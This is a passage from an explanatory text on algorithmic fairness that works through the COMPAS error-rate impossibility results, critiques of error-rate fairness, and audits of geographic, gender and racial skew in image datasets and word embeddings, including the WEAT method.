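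### Chouldechova's identity

The simplest proof is by Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected four quantities, each of which describes one group of defendants:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of those rated high risk who reoffend.
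- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

In a group of n people, pn reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pn × (1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is pn × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. To get the false positive rate, divide this by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p)n. The n cancels, leaving

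FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is just bookkeeping, and it holds whether the prediction comes from software, a judge or a coin toss. In the Broward data, p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups. Then the false positive rates have to be

Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 45%

White defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 28%

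This gap can be closed only by creating another. If the PPV stays at 0.6, lowering the Black false positive rate to 28% means missing 60% of Black reoffenders, compared with 35% of White reoffenders. If the false positive and false negative rates are instead all set to 35% in both groups, a high-risk rating is right for 66% of the Black defendants who receive it and 54% of the White defendants who do. According to ProPublica, when Chouldechova reinterpreted the real scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups, the higher-risk rating was right for 69% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants.

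The actual gap in false positive rates, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, was wider than in the calculation because COMPAS also missed a larger share of White reoffenders. A tool that flags fewer people in a group as high risk also tends to flag fewer who would not reoffend.

Chouldechova also calculated how the gap in false positive rates could affect penalties. If every defendant with a high-risk rating gets a longer penalty than everyone else, the average difference between the groups, among people who would not have reoffended, is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With 100 extra days in jail and COMPAS's error rates, the difference is about 21 more days for Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) found that the gap persisted among people charged with misdemeanours who had few earlier offences,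 which suggests that long criminal records do not explain it.

The base rates are probably too high. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica misapplied its two-year limit, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the positive predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

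### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity is about yes/no ratings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They wanted a score to meet three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. Of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. (This is stricter than the formula in the table, which only requires the two groups to match.)
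- Balance for the negative class. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond roughly to equalized odds, applied to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

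The idea of the proof is to add up the scores. If 20 people have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 6, and calibration means that 6 of them have the outcome. The same goes for every other score, so the average score in a group equals its base rate, p. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. The average over everybody in a group is (1 − p)x + py, and this has to equal p. Rearranging gives

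x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

For a base rate of 51% this is x = 1.04 × (1 − y), and for 39% it is x = 0.64 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone without it has a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears.

Equal base rates guarantee only that some score meets all three conditions, not that every score does. The simplest score that meets them gives everyone the base rate, which is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This holds whether a person or software assigns the scores, and even if the scores use group membership.

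The exception for perfect prediction matters for some lab-built systems. Nobody can foresee most crimes, but people can usually tell whether a photograph contains a face. If a face detector often fails for one group, its makers can't attribute those failures to the theorem, because a better detector could bring the errors close to zero for everyone.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not say which condition to give up. Other researchers have looked for a weaker substitute for calibration that would avoid the conflict. One candidate, base rate tracking, requires only that the gap between the groups' average scores match the gap between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds, except in trivial cases.

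### Two situations that look the same from outside

Another problem with equalized odds is that a violation does not reveal its cause. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two imaginary scenarios. In a concrete version, each scenario is a town where half of the loan applicants are Green and half are Blue, and where 88% of Greens repay but only 12% of Blues do.

In the first town, the lender sees a number that sums up each applicant's financial record. This number averages +1 for people who will repay and −1 for people who will default, with the same random variation in both groups. Because Greens repay more often, the most accurate score adds 1 to the number for a Green and subtracts 1 for a Blue. A Green and a Blue with the same number therefore get scores two points apart, which most people would call profiling.

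In the second town, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, and Greens tend to be wealthier. A Green and a Blue with the same wealth are equally likely to repay, so the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, and the lender doesn't need to know their group.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two towns produce identical statistics for group, score and repayment. In the first town, Greens who repay have scores around 2 (1 for the record and 1 for being Green), and Greens who default have scores around 0. In the second town, Greens' wealth clusters around the same two values in the same proportions. In both towns, a person with score r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), whatever their group. An auditor who has only group, score and repayment data will therefore reach the same verdict on both lenders, whichever test they use.

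Both scores violate equalized odds, and subtracting 1 from every Green's score and adding 1 to every Blue's fixes both. In the first town this removes the profiling, but in the second it puts some Blues ahead of wealthier Greens who are more likely to repay, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". A society might want that, but it is a different policy from removing profiling. Even an auditor who saw the applicants' records and wealth could not tell the two towns apart without knowing or assuming what causes what.

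ProPublica calculated its error rates from the same three columns. The rates show who was affected by the mistakes, but not whether COMPAS was more like the first lender or the second.

### Are error rates the wrong thing to compare?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think error rates are a poor measure of fairness. In their view, a court should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. This typically produces unequal error rates.

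For example, suppose that every defendant has either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending, that the tool correctly identifies each person's risk, and that the court detains anyone above 50%. One group has 100 people at each level. The court detains 100 of them, including 40 who would not have reoffended. In the whole group, 120 people would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 33%. Another group has 50 people at 60% and 150 at 20%. The court detains 50 of them, including 20 of the 140 who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 14%. The rates differ even though the court held everyone to the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination shows in how a court treats people close to the threshold, but an error rate also depends on how many people are far from it.

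A false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws mostly against Black people, and that courts release the new defendants because they are low risk. If this adds 100 people with a 20% risk to the first group, the group's false positive rate drops from 33% to 20%, although nobody in it is better off.

Equalizing false positive rates can also do harm. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. Suppose the right policy is to detain people whose risk of violence is above 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the least harmful way to equalize the rates would be to detain White defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (Their text assigns these thresholds to the opposite groups, but their conclusion only makes sense this way round.)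 Courts would then jail White defendants of fairly low risk and release Black defendants of higher risk, whose victims would mostly live in Black communities. Another way to equalize the rates is to discard information about Black defendants until their scores are barely better than guesses, but then it would be mostly luck which of them went to jail.

The longer 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues) extended the argument to college admissions. Several popular fairness criteria would produce a class both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise have admitted.

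The argument depends on accurate estimates of risk. Where arrests are a biased measure of crime, applying the same threshold to everyone no longer holds them to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which are probably less distorted. The problem doesn't strengthen ProPublica's case, though, because its error rates also rely on arrest records.

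Small differences in risk can also cause large differences in treatment. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) describes a case in which everyone in one group has a risk of 51% and everyone in the other has a risk of 49%. A threshold of 50% then gives the first group a false positive rate of 100% and the second a rate of 0%. The paper's own criterion is therefore violated when the gap in error rates is out of proportion to the gap in base rates.

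The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), defends a more modest use of error rates. She argues that predictive parity is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness is usually about what to do. If the balance of false positives and false negatives differs between groups, she sees this as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it, because the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. This seems the most reasonable position, since it fits the two-town example and still gives an auditor something to investigate.

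Error rates also affect people's incentives, as the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn point out in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022). Suppose an employer's test passes 80% of trained applicants and 20% of untrained ones in one group, but 60% and 40% in another. Training raises the chance of passing by 60 percentage points in the first group but only 20 in the second, so fewer people in the second group may train. The argument applies better to jobs and loans than to COMPAS, which scores defendants before the behavior it predicts would happen.

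Other critics question the standard that Corbett-Davies and Goel start from. The pair count the redlining bank as discriminating because it gives up profit by refusing creditworthy applicants. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias rest on the same reasoning and so reflect the interests of whoever makes the decisions. He prefers to measure how automated decisions change people's welfare. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration deserves special status, because people do not normally consider ordinary hiring unfair for lacking it.

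### What regulators and researchers use

These arguments have not produced an agreed criterion. In employment, the most familiar test is still a form of demographic parity, the American "four-fifths rule". It raises a warning if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's, so an employer who hires 50% of male applicants should hire at least 40% of female ones. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) notes that developers often mistake this rule for the legal definition of discrimination. It is a crude screen that can flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones.

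Its appeal is partly practical, because a regulator can compare selection rates using only the decisions. Comparing error rates also requires knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done, which nobody can observe. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires audits of automated hiring tools to report ratios of selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but does not set a passing threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, but does not prescribe a formula. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates in pretrial risk tools, but according to Corbett-Davies and colleagues it never passed.

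These criteria fit language models less well, because the models produce text and there is often no recorded outcome to check it against. Researchers commonly change only a name or a group in the prompt and compare the answers. This resembles counterfactual fairness but is a weaker test, because it doesn't change other facts about the person that might have been different if they had belonged to another group.

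## Dataset audits: where the training images came from

These fairness criteria all compare groups within test data, so they don't help people who barely appear in it. A dataset audit looks for those people. In November 2017, Shreya Shankar and five colleagues at Google Brain, a Google AI research team, published *No Classification without Representation*, an audit of ImageNet and Google's Open Images.

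### Counting countries

The team estimated each photograph's country from the text around it and from information about its web address. This worked for roughly 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. Of those 2 million, more than 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. India supplied 2% and China 1%, although more than a third of the world's people lived in those two countries. The team could locate a smaller share of ImageNet's 14 million pictures. Of the pictures it located, about 45% were American, 2.1% Indian and 1% Chinese.

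Shankar and colleagues expected some skew, but its size surprised them. They acknowledged that the pictures whose location they could identify might not be typical, though they doubted that this would change the broad pattern. The estimated US share depends heavily on that assumption, and would be only 7% if none of the other 7 million pictures in Open Images were American.

### Testing classifiers on other countries' weddings

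To find out whether the skew affected models, the team tested two publicly released Inception V3 classifiers, one trained on each collection. For test pictures, they asked raters in Hyderabad, India, to search the web for images that matched labels such as "bridegroom" and showed a community the raters belonged to. The raters could not complete the task for some labels, including "infielder", a baseball position, and "Captain America". The team also chose 15 countries and collected geolocated web images of bridegrooms, butchers, police officers and other people, using a classifier similar to Google's Cloud Vision to pick out relevant ones.

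Both models gave the label "bridegroom" a much lower likelihood for the Hyderabad pictures than for the standard test pictures. The ImageNet model often labelled the men "chain mail", a kind of armour, and sometimes "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment". When the team mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the wrong label, the maps highlighted the man's face in every case they looked at, which suggests that the errors were not simply due to ornate wedding clothes.

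In the 15-country test, the Open Images model gave consistently high confidence scores to images of bridegrooms from the United States and Australia, but its scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan ranged from high to very low. For some other labels, scores differed little between countries.

The comparison between countries is better evidence than the Hyderabad test. Models tend to do worse on any new set of pictures, so some of the drop in Hyderabad may have nothing to do with India. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, describe a 2019 project that repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure and found that leading models scored lower on the new photographs.

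Shankar and colleagues acknowledged that they had found the pictures for both tests with tools that rely on image classifiers. This probably hid part of the problem, because a photograph that Google's classifier did not recognise as a wedding was unlikely to enter the test. The paper also plots the models' confidence without giving error rates, so it doesn't show how many bridegrooms the models would mislabel in ordinary use.

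### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet's own team audited its labels, which come from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) examined all 2,832 categories of people, which held about 8% of ImageNet's pictures.

Twelve graduate students first flagged 1,593 categories, with 600,040 pictures, as unsafe. Some were slurs, and others, such as religions and sexual orientations, could offend when applied to a stranger in a photograph. Crowd workers then rated how easy each of the other 1,239 categories was to picture, from 1 to 5. Only 158 averaged 4 or more. The remaining 1,081, with 443,547 pictures, included "hobbyist" (1.2) and "job candidate" (2.6).

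Categories that are hard to picture encourage stereotypes, because search engines return the most distinctive photographs. According to the team's 2019 announcement of the project, the pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

The surviving categories were skewed too. Workers labelled the gender and skin colour of people in 100 pictures from each of 139 categories, and women were under-represented overall. On average, 6.2% of the skin-colour labels in a category were "dark", but the figure was 66% for "rapper" and 35% for "basketball player". Yang and colleagues did not publish the labels, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress the person in the photograph. Without them, outsiders could not use these pictures to compare a model's error rates between groups. Yang and colleagues also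 proposed a tool that would rebalance a category by leaving out some pictures of the larger groups.

ImageNet (2021) announced that the team had removed the rejected categories. The announced number is 2,702, but the sizes of the old and new versions imply that the team removed 2,674 categories and 1,043,587 pictures, which matches the audit. The removed pictures made up 89% of those filed under categories of people.

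The removal seems to have had little effect on the models people built. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 ImageNet-trained models in a popular software library. Twenty dated from after the new version's release, but only one model used it, while 24 used the 2011 version that ImageNet's website no longer offers. The removal also did not change the 1,000-category subset that most research relies on. That subset has only three categories of people, one of which is "bridegroom". Raters gave "bridegroom" the top score of 5 for how easy it is to picture, although Yang and colleagues described the imagery it brings to mind as highly culturally biased.

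### Google's repairs in 2018

Google tried to address the geographical skew more directly with a competition, which Doshi (2018) announced that September in *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition*. Outside researchers were invited to train models on Open Images and have them tested on photographs from other parts of the world, which volunteers had donated through a Google app. According to Sculley, Ivanov and colleagues (2019), in *The Inclusive Images Competition*, the aim was to encourage methods that work for places and cultures that are absent or rare in the training data.

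Entrants could not use any other training data. They did get 1,000 labelled photographs from a first test set, and Google ranked the final models on a second, hidden set. The score, called F2, combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds), and gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

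*Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift* (Ostyakov and Nikolenko, 2019) describes the winning entry, which averaged the predictions of several models. Its main technique was to retrain only the last layer of each model, which turns visual features into labels, on the 1,000 photographs.

| Version of the winning system | F2 on Open Images pictures | F2 on the hidden test |
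|---|---|---|
| Without the 1,000 photographs | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Last layer retrained on the 1,000 photographs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Final mixture of models | 0.63 | 0.39 |

A thousand labelled photographs raised the hidden score by more than half, but it stayed far below the original score on Open Images. Accuracy on the original kind of picture fell somewhat.

The winners probably did not solve the problem Google had set. Ostyakov and Nikolenko noted that the two test sets came from very similar mixes of countries, probably by accident, so the 1,000 photographs were in effect a sample of the hidden test. Their result is encouraging for developers who can collect some labelled pictures from the place where a model will be used, but it provides little evidence about places for which they have none.

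They also disagreed with Google about the cause of the low scores. After inspecting the pictures, they thought most things looked much the same everywhere, and the main difference was how often each label occurred. If they were right, unfamiliar weddings explain only a small part of the drop from 0.74 to 0.25. Some of the drop may come from volunteers, wherever they lived, photographing different subjects from the ones in Open Images.

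Google also added pictures to correct the imbalance. In December 2018, *Adding Diversity to Images with Open Images Extended* (Batra and Barnes, 2018) announced the release of more than 478,000 photographs donated by app users. A large majority came from India, with some from the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. If India's 2% share held for all of Open Images, the collection already had about 180,000 Indian pictures, and the donations at least doubled that number. But even if every donated picture had been Indian, India's share of the combined collection would have been only 7%. Batra and Barnes reported no test of whether the additions improved a classifier, and developers who downloaded only the main collection did not get the donated pictures.

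### The collections behind current models

Newer models that match pictures with text, or generate pictures from text, learn from much larger collections of web images and their captions. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) audited three of these collections: DataComp, Conceptual Captions and Re-LAION, which has about 2 billion pairs with English captions. They took English captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, and used a language model to work out the country from any place name. They used another program to discard pictures that did not show the thing mentioned.

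Basu and colleagues found that the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the Re-LAION pictures they could match to a country. Africa had 3.8% and South America 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). They also compared the dataset with real-world figures, such as the number of cars in each country. On average, a third of countries had less than two-thirds of the pictures expected from those figures.

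There is no sign that the skew has gone away, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison with 2017, when six countries supplied 60% of the located pictures in Open Images. Between 55% and 58% of the English captions gave no location, and for kitchens the figure was above 80%. Some of these pictures may well be American, since people writing for readers in their own country have little reason to name it. Language clearly explains part of the skew, because South America's share rose to 26.4% among Spanish captions.

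Even 1% of a collection of 2 billion images is 20 million, more than all of ImageNet. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether size alone would help. They trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs, with the same amount of computing each time. Going from 10 to 100 billion hardly changed the scores on standard Western tests. But one model's accuracy at guessing where photographs of household items came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and the gap in object recognition between world regions narrowed.

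Other gaps hardly changed. Accuracy on household items from richer and poorer homes differed by about 30 percentage points with either amount of data. The models still picked "male" about 85% of the time when shown a random picture and asked to choose between the labels "male" and "female". This fits the theory that more data helps with rare things but does not correct a skew that is also present in the new data.

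### How filtering adds skew

Much web text does not describe the picture next to it, so developers filter their collections. They often use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and drop every pair below some score. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from the raw version of DataComp, keeping the top 30%.

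English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and passed the filter 48% of the time, which implies they made up about 57% of the captions that passed. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) likewise estimates that English accounts for a third of a random web crawl but most of the pairs in popular collections. The filter also dropped pictures from non-Western websites more often than those from Western ones.

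Among pictures with a single face, there were 42.1% more of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, based on estimates from commercial face-analysis software. Hong and colleagues called this pattern "exclusion amplification". It did not hold for every group. Pictures that CLIP associated with Black people passed the filter more often than those it associated with White people, and those it associated with Asian people passed least often. Hong and colleagues also cautioned that the websites might be part of the cause, since some have better captions than others.

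Wang and colleagues compared models trained on two filtered collections with models trained on an unfiltered English collection of the same size. CLIP filtering improved scores on Western tests, but both filters lowered scores on tests of cultural diversity.

One reason may be how developers choose their filters. DataComp judged filters by the accuracy of models trained on the filtered data, using a set of tests that included ImageNet. A filter that discards photos of Indian weddings barely lowers a model's accuracy on a test that contains few of them, so ImageNet's skew can affect a model that was never trained on ImageNet.

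### From a count to a prediction

Researchers often blame skewed data for bias in models, but they had mostly assumed this link without measuring it. To measure it, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in this earlier LAION collection. The software labelled about 42% of them male and 35% female. It labelled about 28% white, roughly four times the share of the next largest racial group, but could not assign a race to more than half of the people.

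Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of matching pictures that showed women for each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor". They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on the collection associated each category with women, and how often the image generator Stable Diffusion generated a picture of a woman for it. In a linear fit, the share of women in the pictures predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. An audit can therefore give developers a fairly good warning of gender bias before training starts. The results for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared with non-White people.

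Counting how often people or countries appear in a dataset can miss how they are portrayed. Basu and colleagues found that Re-LAION has more images of Norway than of Mexico, but the images of Norway are less varied and mostly show mountains, scenery and bridges. When they prompted Stable Diffusion for cars in India, it generated old and dilapidated ones, although the real photographs showed many kinds.

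A dataset audit also cannot measure how much harm a system causes in use. The same failure to recognise an Indian wedding might spoil a search through someone's holiday photographs or, in a moderation tool, get a family's album taken down. Tests of commercial object-recognition services, described later, come closer to what users experience. Audits would be easier if developers recorded where their pictures came from, as Basu and colleagues urge and as an earlier proposal for "datasheets" would have encouraged.

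## Association tests: stereotypes in word vectors and language models

It is harder to count who appears in text than in photographs, because a sentence can describe someone without saying where they live or what they look like. Researchers studying text therefore tended to test what a program had learned from it. From 2016 they measured how closely word vectors linked groups of people with jobs, family life or unpleasant things, and they later adapted the idea to chatbots.

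### How a program learns word vectors

A word2vec vector starts as a list of random numbers, often 300, which training adjusts to better predict nearby words. GloVe gets a similar result by counting how often words occur within ten words of each other and fitting vectors to those counts.

Two words that seldom share a sentence, such as "nurse" and "midwife", can still get similar vectors because both occur near "patient" and "ward". The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so researchers compare whole vectors by their cosine similarity:

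cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the cosine is 0. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only the vectors' directions affect the result.

### Occupations between "she" and "he"

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found gender stereotypes in Google's word2vec vectors, even though the vectors were trained on Google News articles, many of them written by professional journalists.

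The team subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and measured how far each occupation lay along the resulting direction. Because they had scaled every vector to length 1, this amounts to subtracting the occupation's cosine with "he" from its cosine with "she". The occupations closest to "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian. Those closest to "he" included maestro, skipper, philosopher and captain. "Nurse" was on the female side even though reporting bias makes the phrase "male nurse" more common than "female nurse".

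Ten American crowd workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. Their judgements had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with the word2vec scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the word2vec scores and scores from GloVe was higher, at 0.81. The two sets of vectors were produced from different text with different algorithms, so the stereotypes were probably not specific to Google's method.

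Gender also affected the similarity between words that are not gendered by definition. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated gender's share of a similarity by removing the gender direction from both words' vectors and measuring the percentage by which their cosine similarity fell. For "receptionist" and "softball", it fell by 67%. These indirect associations resemble the problem of proxies, and later experiments showed that they made gender harder to remove from the vectors.

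### Analogies, and why they are weak evidence

The best-known results from the same paper are analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched for pairs of words, x and y, that differ in roughly the way "she" differs from "he". Each pair's score was

cos(she − he, x − y), provided that the distance between x and y is at most 1

The limit on distance keeps the two words related in meaning. For vectors of length 1, it requires a cosine of at least 0.5. The team showed each of 150 resulting analogies to ten crowd workers. For 72 analogies, such as queen and king or convent and monastery, at least five workers rated the pair as appropriate. For 29, such as nurse and surgeon or sewing and carpentry, at least five rated it as a stereotype.

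The analogy in the paper's title came from the standard search, which takes three words and looks for a fourth. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual code for this search excludes the three input words from the possible answers. When someone asks for the word that relates to "woman" as "doctor" relates to "man", the program cannot return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When Nissim and colleagues removed the restriction and repeated some famous searches, the answer changed from "nurse" to "doctor" in one and from "homemaker" to "computer programmer" in another.

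An unrestricted search often just repeats an input word, so getting "doctor" back does not show that the vectors are free of stereotypes. It is about as uninformative as getting "nurse". The same search returns "king" for "man is to king as woman is to …", and accuracy on a standard set of ordinary analogies fell from 74% to 21% when Nissim and colleagues allowed input words as answers.

The search for pairs also gives a word paired with itself a score of zero, so "doctor" and "doctor" could never appear among the 150. Its results depend on settings that have no correct value. With the original settings, the female counterpart of "doctor" is "midwife". It becomes "nurse" with a distance limit of 0.9, "doctors" with a limit of 0.8, and "gynecologist" if the search covers the 100,000 most frequent words instead of 50,000.

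People who expect a biased analogy can also find one by accident. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues, whose first version reported that "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The team had mistakenly run the search backwards, and the actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected this in later versions.

Nissim and colleagues believe that word vectors contain human biases, and object only to using analogies to show them. Their criticism does not apply to the ranking of occupations between "she" and "he", because that method does not search for a missing word.

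### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues borrowed a more systematic method from psychology, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the IAT, a person sorts words into categories as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly the person associates the categories.

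The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, replaces speed with cosine similarity. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y (such as flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). Using sets reduces the effect of any one word's odd second meaning. The association of a single target word w is

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

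The test statistic is the sum of s(w) over X minus the sum over Y. The effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

Take two flowers and two insects, with "love" and "peace" as the pleasant words and "filth" and "poison" as the unpleasant ones. These cosines are invented:

| Target word | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | s |
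|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| daisy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| moth | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

The test statistic is (0.30 + 0.10) − (0.05 − 0.25) = 0.60. The flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.10, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.197, so the effect size is 0.30/0.197 = 1.52.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. It divides the same four words into two pairs in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time. Only the true division, one of six, gives a value as high as 0.60, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 17%. Four words are too few to rule out chance, but with eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, so the p-value can be far smaller.

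The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, and its maximum is 2. If every value of s in the table were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.52, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The test also compares the two sets only with each other, so it counts "moth" on the less pleasant side even though the word lies slightly closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

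### What the test found

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to Stanford's ready-made GloVe vectors and repeated it on Google's word2vec vectors. These are the effect sizes:

| Target words | Attribute words | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
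| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and arts | Male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The first set of target words leaned towards the first set of attributes, and the result was statistically significant, in every test in the table except the one on young and old people's names in word2vec. Psychologists had already found the same associations in people, but Caliskan and colleagues warned against comparing the effect sizes in people with those in word vectors, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words and nobody can tell how much the writers of the text differed from one another.

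Similar stereotypes also appeared in Google Translate, a product that people were using. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with this pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". The example makes it more plausible that language software picks up such associations from text and passes them on to users, though it doesn't prove that word vectors caused the translations.

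### Dependence on the word lists

The results for names suggest that measured bias can depend heavily on the choice of vectors and words. The gap between European American and African American names was much smaller in word2vec than in GloVe. The word2vec vectors were trained on Google's news collection, which had roughly a tenth as much text, so they are less reliable for rare names.

Caliskan and colleagues ran a second test with names from a well-known study of job applications, using two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words from earlier psychological research. The longer list gave an effect size of 1.50 in GloVe and 1.24 in word2vec, while the shorter one gave 1.28 and 0.72. The longer list may have produced larger effects because it counts "jail" and "poverty" as unpleasant words. American news and web pages may mention these near African American names because of real differences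 in imprisonment and income, which is not quite the same as finding the names unpleasant. The association also appeared with the shorter list, which instead has words like "agony", "nasty" and "awful", so "jail" and "poverty" cannot fully explain it.

Caliskan and colleagues took every word list from earlier studies, which protected them from the suspicion that they had picked words to get a result but did not make the lists suitable for other purposes. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that an existing Spanish version of the test had translated the English lists too literally. Nearly all of its nouns for both science and the arts were grammatically feminine. In languages like Spanish, words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors whatever they mean. The test was therefore partly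 measuring grammar, and the team had to write new lists.

### Is an accurate association a bias?

Caliskan and colleagues also compared word vectors with labour and census statistics. For each of 50 occupations, they calculated how much closer the word was to female terms than to male ones, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all those terms. The correlation between this measure and the percentage of women in each occupation, according to 2015 US labour statistics, was 0.90. Caliskan called this "very very surprising" in Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*. For first names used by both men and women, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

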